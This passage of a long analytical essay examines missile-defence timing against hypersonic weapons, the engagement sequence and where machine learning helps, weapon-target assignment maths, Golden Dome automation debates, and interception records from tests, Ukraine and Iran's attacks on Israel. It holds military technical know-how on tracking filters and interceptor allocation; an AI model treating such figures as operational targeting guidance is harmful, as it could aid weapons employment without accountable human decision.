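Griffin was also talking about tracking, which is harder than detection. A satellite that detects a warm dot can direct a radar to it. Sending an interceptor to meet the glider requires a much more precise track, and in 2023 Wright and Tracy themselves acknowledged that the existing satellites might not provide one. The newer American sensors in low orbit are meant to provide it.

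Wright and Tracy doubt that the new sensors are the most urgent purchase. They argue that ground radars already detect regional gliders early enough for a short-range interceptor to engage them, so faster interceptors would help more. They cite a Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships around an aircraft carrier detect a glider and the group shoots it down without much help from space. Their argument is persuasive for a group of ships, but a satellite's few extra minutes would be more useful to an isolated air base with no radar in front of it, or to any defence meant to engage gliders far from their targets.

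### Where 90 seconds could come from

| Missile | First seen by | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|
| Glide vehicle at 30 km altitude and 3 km/s | Radar at the target, 620 km away | About 200 seconds |
| The same glide vehicle | Radar at the target, 400 km away | About 130 seconds |
| Hypersonic cruise missile at 20 km altitude and Mach 6 | Radar at the target, 500 km away | About 280 seconds |
| Ballistic warhead on an 8,100 km arc | Powerful radar at the target, 3,700 km away | About 13 minutes |
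| Glide vehicle from western Russia to the eastern United States | Satellite, soon after launch | More than 20 minutes |

None of these times is 90 seconds. At 3 km/s, a missile covers 270 km in 90 seconds, less than half the distance to the radar horizon. But some realistic assumptions do give Michael's number.

Late detection is one reason a defender might have little time. A radar might face the wrong way, sit behind a ridge, or be too weak to detect a small target beyond 270 km, and the defender might have no satellite warning to make up for it.

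The steps before launch also take up time. Suppose a battery detects the glider at 400 km and wants to hit it 40 km away with an interceptor that averages 1.8 km/s. The interceptor needs about 22 seconds to get there, during which the glider covers 67 km, so the battery has to fire when the glider is still about 107 km away. This leaves a little under 100 seconds to establish a track, identify the object and decide whether to fire. For a local defence without outside help, 90 seconds is therefore a fair estimate of the time for everything before the shot. If it detected the glider at the full 620 km, the battery would have about 170 seconds.

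The version Michael gave on the All-In podcast was instead about a shot from space before the payload separates from its rocket. An intercontinental rocket burns for three to five minutes. If satellites and command systems use up the first minute or two, 90 seconds is a reasonable guess at what remains, although the interceptor must also complete its flight in that time. An ordinary ballistic missile on the same rocket would leave the same amount of time, so the argument is about boost-phase defence and has little to do with hypersonic flight. The window would be shorter still for a regional glider. Wright and Tracy allow about a minute and a half for its entire powered ascent, so no time would remain after detection.

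Michael's reason for the deadline, that the payload is hard to pick out among decoys, also fits a glider badly. It applies only during the short stretch when the glider coasts above the atmosphere. Once the glider is back in the air, lightweight decoys fall behind and the glider glows.

A hypersonic missile's whole flight lasts longer than 90 seconds, since the booster of a regional glider alone burns for about that long. The United States would also get more than 90 seconds' warning of an intercontinental attack while its satellites were working. The Pirate Wires version, with a barrage already on its way in, makes sense for a base or a ship in a regional war. Washington or Chicago would have so little warning only if nearly every sensor failed until the missiles were a few hundred kilometres away.

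The barrage does help Michael in another way. If 20 missiles come over the horizon together, a crew with 200 seconds has 10 seconds for each. A crew that could comfortably handle one glider may be overwhelmed by 20, and 20 ordinary ballistic missiles would strain it too. The number of missiles is therefore a better argument for automation than their speed.

### Which claims about speed and surprise hold

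People who buy or operate weapons tend to be more impressed by hypersonic missiles than people who model them. In *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses*, White (2026) argues for buying them in large numbers. White ran the Pentagon's hypersonics work from 2018 to 2023 and now advises Lockheed Martin and GE Aerospace, which make such weapons and, as the study discloses, helped pay for it. White contends that China and Russia have surrounded themselves with air defences and fast missiles, which have cut the time available in a battle from hours or days to minutes. American cruise missiles fly slower than sound, so a mobile launcher has moved by the time they arrive, and good defences may shoot them down on the way. The Army's new glider can hit a target about 1,700 miles (2,700 km) away in minutes.

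This is plainly right when the comparison is with subsonic cruise missiles, which need three hours to cover 2,700 km at 900 km/h. But White says little about how hypersonic weapons compare with a ballistic missile whose warhead can steer, which Wright and Tracy consider the decisive comparison, and the study's examples tend to obscure it. White repeats a remark by Pete Hegseth, made before he became defence secretary, that Chinese missiles could strike American carriers in the Pacific within 20 minutes. The figure is believable, since it corresponds to 3,000 km at an average of 2.5 km/s, but it would be much the same if China had no gliders. White attributes it to China's ballistic missiles and gliders together, and two of the three weapons pictured as China's "hypersonic strike capabilities" are ballistic missiles.

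White also calls hypersonic weapons "inherently survivable" because they fly high and fast and manoeuvre unpredictably. Wright and Tracy calculate that this is true of a glider that begins its dive at about Mach 10, but much less true of one that has already lost speed by flying a long way or turning.

*An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat* is more pessimistic. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson wrote it for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO think tank in Germany. One served for years with Dutch Patriot units and the other is an American fighter pilot. The paper says low flight delays detection and leaves the crew "mere seconds" to verify, identify, prioritise, decide and engage. It gives no distance or speed for this estimate, and the horizon calculation allows minutes if the radar is pointed the right way. Some of the paper's figures are also rather high. It lists Russia's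 Tsirkon cruise missile at more than Mach 9, but Wright and Tracy report Mach 5 to 6, and a scramjet burning jet-type fuel could not reach Mach 9.

Even so, they set out the questions that the crew has to settle in the time and that the models leave out: whether the missile is heading for a place on the defence list, whether it might be carrying a nuclear warhead, which interceptors are left, and how many to fire. They also point out that a cruise missile's launch may be harder to spot than a glider's. The X-51A's booster, for instance, burned for less than half a minute, so a satellite would have had little time to notice it.

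At long range, a hypersonic glider arrives a few minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc but later than one on a flattened arc, so the claim that hypersonic weapons arrive soonest is false. A country with infrared satellites, or with allies who share data from theirs, can also see the glider coming. At regional range, hypersonic weapons arrive sooner than subsonic cruise missiles but not sooner than ballistic missiles. Surprise is more of a danger at this range because the gliders are dimmer, their boosters can be small, and a radar at the target detects low-flying weapons late. A state that relies on ground radar alone has reason to worry about surprise at any range.

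The best-supported claim about hypersonic missiles is that their paths are hard to predict, which makes warning less useful. A defender can know for 20 minutes that a glider is coming without knowing where it is going. At 270 km from its apparent target, the Mach 10 glider would be 90 seconds away if it held its speed. With the 30-degree turn that Wright and Tracy describe, it could still come down nearly 80 km to one side, well outside the area that a Patriot battery at the apparent target could protect. The battery's crew may therefore have watched the glider for two minutes and still be unsure whether it is theirs to shoot at. Faster software would shorten the crew's other tasks, but it cannot detect a turn that the glider has not yet made.

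## What AI does in an interception

Emil Michael's next two premises are that people cannot sort the targets and assign weapons to them in the time available, and that AI can. An interception consists of eight tasks, together called the engagement sequence, though these premises make it sound like one quick decision. Software that nobody would now call AI has done some of these tasks for decades.

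| Task | What conventional software does | What machine learning could add | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags heat or radar echoes that stand out from the background | Fewer false alarms from fires, clouds and glints | Confirms the alarm and passes on the warning |
| Tracking | Turns a series of measurements into a position, speed and acceleration | Better estimates when the target swerves | Little, unless sensors disagree |
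| Predicting the path | Projects the track forward using the laws of motion | Odds on where the target may turn | Judges which places are in danger |
| Discrimination | Compares brightness, size and motion with a library of known objects | Fainter differences, drawn from several sensors | Settles doubtful cases from context |
| Assignment | Calculates which interceptor to fire at which target | Better estimates of each shot's chances | Decides what to protect first and how many interceptors to save |
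| Authorisation | Checks the target against preset rules | Warnings about unusual cases | Approves each shot, supervises, or sets the rules beforehand |
| Guidance | Steers the interceptor | The same as for tracking | Almost nothing |
| Checking the kill | Compares the tracks before and after the collision | Faster reading of the debris | Decides whether to fire again, if there is time |

Guidance has long been automatic. In a 1999 test of the American ground-based interceptor, data from the test range guided the missile close to its target. The kill vehicle, the part that strikes the target, then steered itself into the collision, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

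Authorisation can be automatic too. The Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot both have modes in which the crew sets conditions in advance, such as a target's speed, height and heading, and the system fires at whatever meets them unless somebody stops it. This is rule-based automation. Engineers wrote the rules and can read them afterwards to find out why the system fired, which does not guarantee that the rules were right. (Crews using both systems have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.)

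To build a learned model, engineers instead show it many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are accurate. Most of the machine learning proposed for missile defence uses small models of this kind, each trained for one task. Large language models, such as Claude, are also learned models, but they are far bigger and more general, and are trained mainly on text.

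Rule-based systems can already fire within seconds, faster than a person can, so the case for AI has to be that it does some of these tasks better than those systems do.

### Following a target that swerves

Most tracking software uses some form of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960. The filter stores an estimate of the target's position and motion, and a figure for how wrong that estimate may be. For each new sensor measurement, it projects the estimate forward to the time of the measurement, compares the projection with the measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement.

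How far it moves depends on which of the two is more reliable. In the simplest case the fraction is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the projection and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the projection is typically wrong by 30 metres and the radar by 40. K is then 900 / (900 + 1,600), or 0.36. If the radar puts the target 50 metres to the left of the projection, the filter shifts its estimate 18 metres to the left. The typical error falls to 24 metres, better than either source alone.

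The filter projects the target's position forward by assuming how the target moves, and that assumption fails when the target swerves. A target that accelerates sideways at 4 g, four times the acceleration of gravity, is 20 centimetres off its projected line after a tenth of a second and 20 metres off after one second. A long spell of steady flight makes the problem worse. As the projections keep proving accurate, P, the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, shrinks. K, the weight given to new measurements, shrinks with it, so the filter makes only a small correction when the target swerves and a large one is needed. Engineers can keep P artificially high, but then the estimate jumps about with every sensor error.

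A common remedy is to run several filters side by side, each with a different assumption about the target's manoeuvre, and give more weight to those whose recent predictions match the measurements. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro, 2026) tests a learned alternative. It keeps the standard filter and adds a small neural network that uses the filter's recent errors to estimate how quickly the target's acceleration is changing. The network learned by trial and error in simulated engagements. An interceptor flying at about 2.5 km/s had to pass within 25 centimetres of a target flying at 3 to 4 km/s, which either weaved smoothly or changed direction abruptly.

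| Target's behaviour | Standard filter | Several filters | Standard filter with learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasive manoeuvre | 81% | 71% | 86% |
| Weaving or jinking, as in training | 40% | 47% | 62% |
| Weaving at a changing rate (new) | 23% | 31% | 58% |
| Weaving with sudden reversals (new) | 26% | 31% | 46% |
| A single step in acceleration (new) | 83% | 72% | 72% |

The percentages are the share of 5,000 simulated flights that passed within 25 centimetres of the target. On the manoeuvres used in training, the gain from 40 to 62 per cent is nearly as large as the gain from firing a second interceptor with the standard filter. Two such interceptors would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, if their misses were independent.

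This is good evidence that machine learning can improve a defence. But the gain comes in the last seconds of the interceptor's flight, when no person is involved, so it would be just as large if an officer had approved the shot. Swerving also remains a good defence for the attacker. The learned version succeeded 91 per cent of the time when Gaudet and colleagues gave it the target's true velocity instead of an estimate, so imperfect tracking had lowered its success rate by 29 percentage points.

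### Learning from simulated flights

In the last row of the table, the plain filter beat the learned one by 83 per cent to 72, which shows that a learned filter can do worse than a plain one when a target behaves in a way that training did not cover. The learned filter did well on the other two new manoeuvres, so it had not just memorised its training set. But the same simulator produced every flight, with the same models of drag, sensors and fins, and a real missile could differ from the training examples in all of those at once.

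Developers train the models on simulations because they have little real flight data. Few hypersonic gliders have flown, and their owners do not share the measurements with countries developing defences against them. A model trained on simulations learns the simulator's errors along with the physics.

*Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (Baradaran, 2025) combines three kinds of neural network to predict a hypersonic missile's path, using training data from a simulated five-minute flight that begins at 5.1 km/s. The simulated missile has a lift-to-drag ratio of 1.4, about half what the American HTV-2 achieved. The simulation's equations leave out the curvature of the Earth, which at that speed offsets about 40 per cent of a glider's weight. They change the missile's speed and angle of climb but not its heading, so it never turns. High accuracy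 on such data is therefore very little evidence of how well the network would predict the path of a glider that does turn.

Better simulators exist and would fix those faults, but not the problem of an opponent who adapts. Conventional software can already use physics to calculate the area a glider can reach. A learned model could estimate where in that area the glider is likely to go, based on how such gliders have flown before and what they might be aimed at. Those estimates would help against an attacker who flies predictable routes, but an attacker who suspected that the defence relied on them could send the glider somewhere unlikely, or begin a turn towards one target and finish at another.

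### Telling warheads from decoys

Machine learning can help distinguish the payload from decoys after separation if the sensors detect a difference between them. A heavy warhead may wobble differently from a light balloon or cool more slowly, and a model that combines radar and infrared satellite measurements might find a pattern too faint for a person or a simple rule to detect.

AI can't pick out a warhead if the attacker makes it indistinguishable from the decoys. For example, an attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon and release nine empty ones that look and move the same. With nothing in the data to separate them, even the best possible classifier can only give each balloon a 10 per cent chance of holding the warhead, and a faster computer wouldn't improve those odds.

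Much of the work on discrimination therefore goes into getting better data. In written testimony to Congress, Collins (2026), the general who directs the US Missile Defense Agency, described a large new radar in Alaska built for this purpose and a successful test of object-classification software on an older radar nearby. Collins also described two prototype satellites, due for launch in 2029, that are meant to follow ballistic missiles from launch and pick out the dangerous objects. Because software cannot remove all the uncertainty, it is also sensible that the next ground-based interceptor, due in 2030, will carry several kill vehicles, so that one rocket can attack more than one candidate.

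Gliders pose a different problem, since light decoys fall behind them in the air. Software might identify the type of glider from its flight. Baradaran describes earlier research by Bartusiak and colleagues, who trained models to distinguish types of glider and re-entry vehicle from segments of their paths. The models became more accurate as the flight went on, but a defender needs the answer early. If a type of glider can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the crew would not know which it carried even if the software identified the type correctly.

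### Which interceptor for which missile

Assigning interceptors to missiles is an ordinary optimisation problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades, so it may need AI less than the number of possible assignments suggests. That number grows fast, reaching 20²⁰ with 20 interceptors and 20 missiles.

Each incoming missile j gets a value V_j, the harm it would do if it got through. Interceptor i has a probability p_ij of hitting it. If misses are independent, the expected loss is

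Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

where x_ij is 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it does not. The product is the chance that missile j survives everything fired at it. The software looks for the assignment that makes the total smallest.

Suppose two missiles are worth 10 and 4, the defender has three interceptors, and each hits with probability 0.7. A missile then survives one shot with probability 0.3, two with 0.09 and three with 0.027.

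| Fired at the first missile | Fired at the second | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |

A crew could find the best split without listing every one by assigning interceptors one at a time, each to the missile where it prevents the most expected loss. The first goes to the more valuable missile, where it prevents an expected loss of 7. The second goes to the other missile, where it prevents 2.8, compared with 2.1 as a second shot at the more valuable one. The third goes to the more valuable missile, where it prevents 2.1, compared with 0.84 as a second shot at the other. This method always finds the best split when all the interceptors are equally effective against a given missile, but it can fail when they differ.

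Exact methods are fast even then, without using machine learning. A solver working directly on the formula needs tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets, according to Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*. Better methods rewrite the problem as a choice among sets of weapons for each target, and generate only the sets that could improve the answer. On a desktop computer with a several-year-old processor, the fastest of these assigned 40 weapons to 20 targets in about a hundredth of a second, and 400 weapons to 400 targets in about half a second. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) introduced that method in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* and handled problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

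In a real attack, targets disappear and new ones arrive. Pytlak and colleagues handle this by re-solving the problem after each round of shots with whatever is left. They report that learning-based methods took several hours on multi-stage problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets. The comparison is a bit unfair, because those methods also had to decide how many weapons to hold back for attacks that had not started. Learning might eventually help with that decision, which depends on guessing what the enemy will do next.

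The harder part of assigning interceptors is getting the inputs right. If the interceptors in the example hit with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, the best plan is to fire all three at the first missile, for an expected loss of 7.43 against 7.7 for the two–one split. An optimiser that wrongly assumed 0.7 would choose the split, however fast it ran. The values assigned to the defended sites matter just as much. No one should leave a model to work out during an attack how much an air base is worth compared with a suburb. Commanders and political leaders can settle that beforehand.

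Time to check whether an interceptor has destroyed its target is also valuable. If the defender can fire one interceptor at each missile, observe the results and only then use the third (on the more valuable missile if both survive), the expected loss drops from 2.1 to about 1.5. A fast missile leaves no time for this check. Faster software could recover some of that time, so this is a case where saving seconds matters.

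### What a language model could contribute

A language model is a poor fit for the inner part of this sequence. The filter that Gaudet and colleagues simulated updates its estimate 500 times a second, while a language model typically needs seconds to produce an answer of any length. A glider at 3 km/s would travel several kilometres in that time. The model would also use more computing power and be less predictable than a small, specialised program that does the same job exactly.

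It could be much more useful before an attack. Engineers could use it to write and test tracking software, search for gaps in the rules of engagement, or invent difficult scenarios for exercises. During an attack it might summarise the situation for a commander, who would have to be able to check the summary against the display.

One proposal is to use AI to connect old systems to new ones. Radars, ships and command posts built decades apart describe the same target in different formats. Biltgen, a specialist quoted in an article that the campaign blog space4peace (2025) reposted, said AI models can now translate between data standards and write the services that let systems work together. This is plausible, and it would help with a problem the Pentagon has spent years trying to solve. Its programme for connecting sensors and weapons, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is described as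 challenging and unfinished in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. Having a model write a translator that engineers then test would be safer than having the model translate live, when confusing feet with metres could send an interceptor to the wrong place.

A supplier's refusal to provide a language model could slow the building of a missile defence, but it would not by itself stop a battery from tracking or shooting. The published research on tracking and assignment gives no reason to think Claude would pick out the warhead, though the argument with Anthropic treated that as a possibility.

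### What the Pentagon is building

C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications), the software that now connects American missile defences, has already been used in combat. Collins told Congress that in the Middle East it combined data from satellites and ground sensors, and let Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems engage targets beyond the range of their own radars. The agency plans to build on C2BMC for Golden Dome, and is adding AI and machine learning across its systems to allocate weapons better in large raids that come in several waves. Separate software to connect the Army's, Navy's and Air Force's own networks is due in 2027 and 2028.

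General Guetlein has called the new command network Golden Dome's "secret sauce". A consortium of nine companies is working on it, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026) reports that Guetlein's office has also set up ApexR, which gathers sensor data and uses AI to interpret them.

Officials have sometimes described AI's role in modest terms and sometimes in ambitious ones. In February 2026 a Golden Dome official said AI would sort large amounts of data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which leaves the decision with a person, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). In September, Guetlein went further, saying that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards "more and more automation"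 as the threat accelerates, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the boldest claim, about a test in June 2026. In a statement quoted by the news site The Debrief, he called it Golden Dome's "first milestone test" and said that a directed-energy system named Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously" found and destroyed many targets, and had defeated every threat. The targets were drones and cruise missiles.

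The generals in charge gave a plainer account in August. Guetlein said the programme had held two tests, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, but did not name the equipment. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, told a conference that the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, DefenseScoop reports. The White Sands test was probably the one Hegseth described, though neither general is reported to have named the autonomous system. Guetlein called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the programme has to do for 2028.

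If Hegseth's account is accurate, the test showed that software can run the whole sequence against several slow targets. That matters for defending bases, but it is weak evidence about stopping hypersonic missiles, because an ordinary cruise missile flies at about a twelfth of the speed of a Mach 10 glider. A laser also has to stay on one target for several seconds, and a glider's skin is built to withstand heat. "Autonomously" could also mean that an operator was watching and could have stopped each shot.

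A more relevant test, Project Maverick, is due in 2027. Collins testified that this demonstration on the US east coast is to track and engage hypersonic gliders by combining data from elevated sensors. He also said that two prototype tracking satellites have already supplied data precise enough to direct a shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track* reports a plan to have 158 missile-tracking satellites in orbit.

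The Glide Phase Interceptor, which is meant for gliders, will come later. Collins told Congress in April 2026 that an extra $475 million had brought its delivery forward from 2035 to 2031, still two years after the deadline Congress set. Northrop Grumman, which is developing it, expects to reach the preliminary design review by 2028. Defense Daily's *MDA Says GPI To Deliver Four Years Faster After Previous Delays* mentions technological problems as well as money as causes of the earlier delay. For several years, the command network may be able to follow a glider across an ocean but have nothing to fire at it until it comes within reach of a short-range battery.

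### Whether people are the weak point

Biltgen said that "the human is the weak point in the loop" and that a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios if engineers had properly verified it. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has argued that Golden Dome's battle management must be fully autonomous because of the timelines (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

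Other industry proposals are milder than they first appear. Defense One (2025) quotes Wald, of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, on moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cutting a crew from a dozen to two. But Wald also says the software would give recommendations for an intercept. If a person must then accept the recommendation, the smaller crew is still in the loop.

Automating the other tasks in an interception leaves more time for the last human decision, which weakens the argument that speed requires removing it. A local battery that detects a glider 400 km away has a little under 100 seconds before it must fire. If the crew has to work out the track and the assignment by hand, it may run out of time. If the radar and its software need 20 seconds to settle the track and a fraction of a second to propose an interceptor, the officer has more than a minute to approve or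 reject the proposal. For a single missile, Michael's second premise is therefore true of people working without modern software, but doubtful when they have it.

An officer facing 20 missiles could approve a single plan for all of them, but will fall behind if every revision also needs approval, because the plan goes out of date when a glider turns or an interceptor misses. In this case it makes sense to let the system fire by itself within set limits while a person watches and can stop it.

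An interception from space leaves the least time for a human decision, because the interceptor's flight uses up much of the 90 seconds. Someone would have to give permission in advance. That permission could be limited to launches from certain areas during a declared alert, require two independent sensors to agree, and exclude space launches that the other country has announced. A person would still decide whether to allow force, and would have time to think about it.

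Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and work in industry, argue for rules of this kind. They object that Guetlein, in describing rising automation, did not specify who decides that the threat has accelerated or which shots the system must refuse. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found interceptors and launches but no rule connecting sensor to shooter. The nine-company consortium is working on the network, but building a network that can carry firing orders does not determine who may give them.

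Their examples also count against the idea that slow human reactions are the main problem. Drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia for 17 nights in a row in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish what they were for, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan after arriving at the same time as a friendly one. Faster software would not have helped at Langley, where the base had more than two weeks to respond. It might have helped at Tower 22 if the sensors had recorded a difference between the two drones.

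Gopalaswamy and Dant's model for advance authorisation is Israel's Home Front Command, which issues warnings within seconds of a radar detection under rules written beforehand. The comparison helps with the method but understates the stakes, because a false siren only sends people to shelters temporarily, while mistakenly firing an interceptor at a foreign rocket cannot be undone.

Major General Frank Lozano, who has been seeking more AI in the US Army's fire control, said that planners must define which decisions algorithms can make and which a human has to make, according to Defense Daily's *Lozano*. The decision to switch Golden Dome from having a human approve each shot to firing by itself clearly belongs to a human. Officials could make it hours or days before an attack, as a crisis builds, so a 90-second deadline is no reason to automate it.

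## How well interception works

In his argument, Emil Michael assumes that an interceptor will hit its target. Engineers describe an interceptor's reliability by its single-shot kill probability, p, the chance that one interceptor destroys one missile.

### From one shot to a whole attack

An interceptor that hits with probability p = 0.8 misses one time in five, so a careful defender fires more than one at each missile. The missile gets through only if all n interceptors miss. If the misses are independent, the probability of this, called leakage, is (1 − p)^n. With two shots it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the defence stops 96 per cent of missiles.

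Stopping a whole attack is harder than stopping one missile, because the defence has to stop every missile. If it has a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all ten missiles in an attack is 0.96^10, about 66 per cent. For an attack of fifty missiles, the chance is 0.96^50, about 13 per cent.

Whether 13 per cent is a bad result depends on the warheads. On average, two of the fifty missiles get through. The defence has prevented nearly all the damage if those two carry ordinary explosives, but the country may have lost two cities if they carry nuclear weapons.

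### When every shot shares the same fault

Two interceptors of the same design, fired at the same object, can miss for the same reason, so their chances of success are not independent. The American Physical Society panel points out that extra interceptors don't help if a common design flaw causes the misses, or if the defence can't tell the warhead from the objects around it.

Suppose software picks out the right object 90 per cent of the time, and every shot at a missile relies on that choice. The defence then stops a given missile with probability 0.9 × 0.96, or 0.864. Its chance of stopping all ten drops from 66 per cent to about 23 per cent (0.864^10).

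| Shots at each missile (p = 0.8) | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Chance of stopping all of 50 | Chance of stopping all of 10 if software finds the warhead 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | Almost nil | 4% |
| 2 | 66% | 13% | 23% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% | 32% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 34% |

A third and fourth interceptor help a lot when misses are independent, but little when the software has chosen the wrong object. If it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, even unlimited shots at the chosen objects could not raise the chance of stopping all ten weapons above 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. The defender could also fire at the second most likely object, but that uses up interceptors quickly.

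This example assumes that the software makes its mistakes independently for each missile. It might instead fail against the whole attack, perhaps because the enemy uses a decoy that the software's developers did not anticipate. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, the defence stops all ten missiles about 60 per cent of the time, but one time in ten it stops none of them. The average number that get through is the same in both cases, about 1.4. A defender would have trouble discovering this second weakness in advance, since the tests would probably not include that decoy.

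By the same arithmetic, better AI could help more than extra interceptors. With two shots at each of the ten missiles, improving the software from 90 to 99 per cent, if the sensor data allow it, would raise the chance of stopping them all from 23 to 60 per cent. Buying ten more interceptors instead, for a third shot at each missile, would raise it only to 32 per cent.

AI could also increase p by steering interceptors better, and save interceptors by predicting which missiles will land harmlessly. It can't fix a rocket motor that fails in flight or supply more interceptors when the launchers are empty.

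### Tests against intercontinental missiles

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is the only one the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. It destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the panel's revised assessment of February 2025. That is 55 per cent, but with so few tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.32 to 0.77. The tests also included three types of kill vehicle, which have different success rates. The record has improved, and the last four tests, from 2014 to 2023, all succeeded.

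Because a single interceptor has a low chance of stopping its target, the operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. If that chance is 55 per cent, four independent shots would stop a missile 96 per cent of the time. If it is 32 per cent, they would do so 79 per cent of the time. At four shots each, the 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects, but ten missiles, each with one convincing decoy, would present 20 objects.

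Nobody knows whether the shots would be independent, since the system has fired more than one interceptor at a target in only one test, and then only two. Other test conditions also favoured the defence:

- In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background.
- Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile.
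- Decoys, when there were any, were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference.
- The system has never faced several missiles at once.

The panel concluded that the capability of American defences against North Korean intercontinental missiles is low and will probably still be low in 15 years. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, saying the system "has demonstrated the capability to defend the U.S. homeland" against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The panel also accepts that the system may provide some protection against the simplest attacks, so the two judgements differ mainly over how likely North Korea is to launch such an attack. The panel did not assess manoeuvring and gliding warheads, or the missiles of Russia and China, all of which would be harder to stop.

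The Navy's SM-3 also hit an intercontinental-range target in a test near Hawaii in November 2020. Although conditions were highly favourable, the ship had to move to a better position and the interceptor had to make its largest course correction of any test.

Rocket motor problems delayed the next ground-based interceptor by 18 months, and it was still awaiting its design review in August 2026, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

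### Kinzhal and Tsirkon in Ukraine

Wartime claims about interceptions need caution. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with an almost perfect record against Iraqi Scud missiles. In his lecture *“Golden Dome”: A Scientific and Technical Assessment* (2026), Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society panel, says there was no clear evidence that Patriot had stopped even one.

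Patriot has since improved a great deal, and Ukraine has used it against two types of missile that Russia calls hypersonic. In May 2023 Ukraine's air force said that a Patriot battery had shot down a Kinzhal over Kyiv, and the Pentagon confirmed it a few days later. Later that month Ukraine said it had shot down six Kinzhals in one night. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, denied that Russia had fired that many, and Russia said that a Kinzhal had hit a Patriot system. American officials acknowledged some damage to the system.

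In August 2024 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, published totals for the war up to then, claiming that Ukraine had shot down 28 of 111 Kinzhals and two of six Tsirkon cruise missiles (often spelled Zircon). Six missiles are too few to give a useful rate. The Kinzhal figure, about 25 per cent, is not an estimate of p either, because it covers the whole country and most of Ukraine had no Patriot nearby. A Kinzhal that hit an undefended airfield is counted among the 111 even though nobody fired at it. The confirmed interception shows that Patriot can hit a Kinzhal, but these totals cannot be used to work out how often it succeeds when fired at one.

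### Iran's attacks on Israel

Iran's missile attacks provide much more data. Iran fired one large barrage at Israel in October 2024, fought a 12-day war with it in June 2025, and went to war with Israel and the United States on 28 February 2026.

| | October 2024 | June 2025 | First ten weeks of the 2026 war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired at Israel | 200, of which 20 failed early | About 500 | 650 |
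| Reached the ground or released their bomblets | About 45 | 50–60 | About 65 |
| Share that did not | 75% of the remaining 180 | 88–90% | Almost 90% |
| Known American interceptor use | 12 fired by the Navy | More than 150 THAAD, about 80 SM-3 | More than half the THAAD stock, 30–60% of the SM-3 stock |

The 2024 figures come from Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, which used a video filmed from a suburb of Amman to count missiles and interceptors. Israel and the US Navy fired 30 interceptors at the missiles while they were in space. Of the 180 missiles, 165 carried on towards Israel, so the interceptors destroyed at most 15. Perhaps half of the interceptors missed, or the defenders may have fired two at each of 15 missiles and stopped all of them.

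Shorter-range interceptors stopped many more. They were about 80 per cent effective around Tel Aviv, but only about 65 per cent effective at Nevatim air base, the target of roughly half the missiles. The attack may have overwhelmed the base's defences, and Israel may also have let some missiles fall on open ground there to save interceptors for the city. If the defences were overwhelmed, a larger attack reduces the chance of stopping each missile, an effect the leakage formula leaves out.

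The figures for June 2025 come from *Shallow Ramparts*, a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank in Philadelphia. More THAAD batteries may have helped Israel do better than in 2024, but it also faced smaller and less organised attacks. Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers and sealed the entrances to underground missile bases, so Iran never managed a barrage as large as the one in October 2024.

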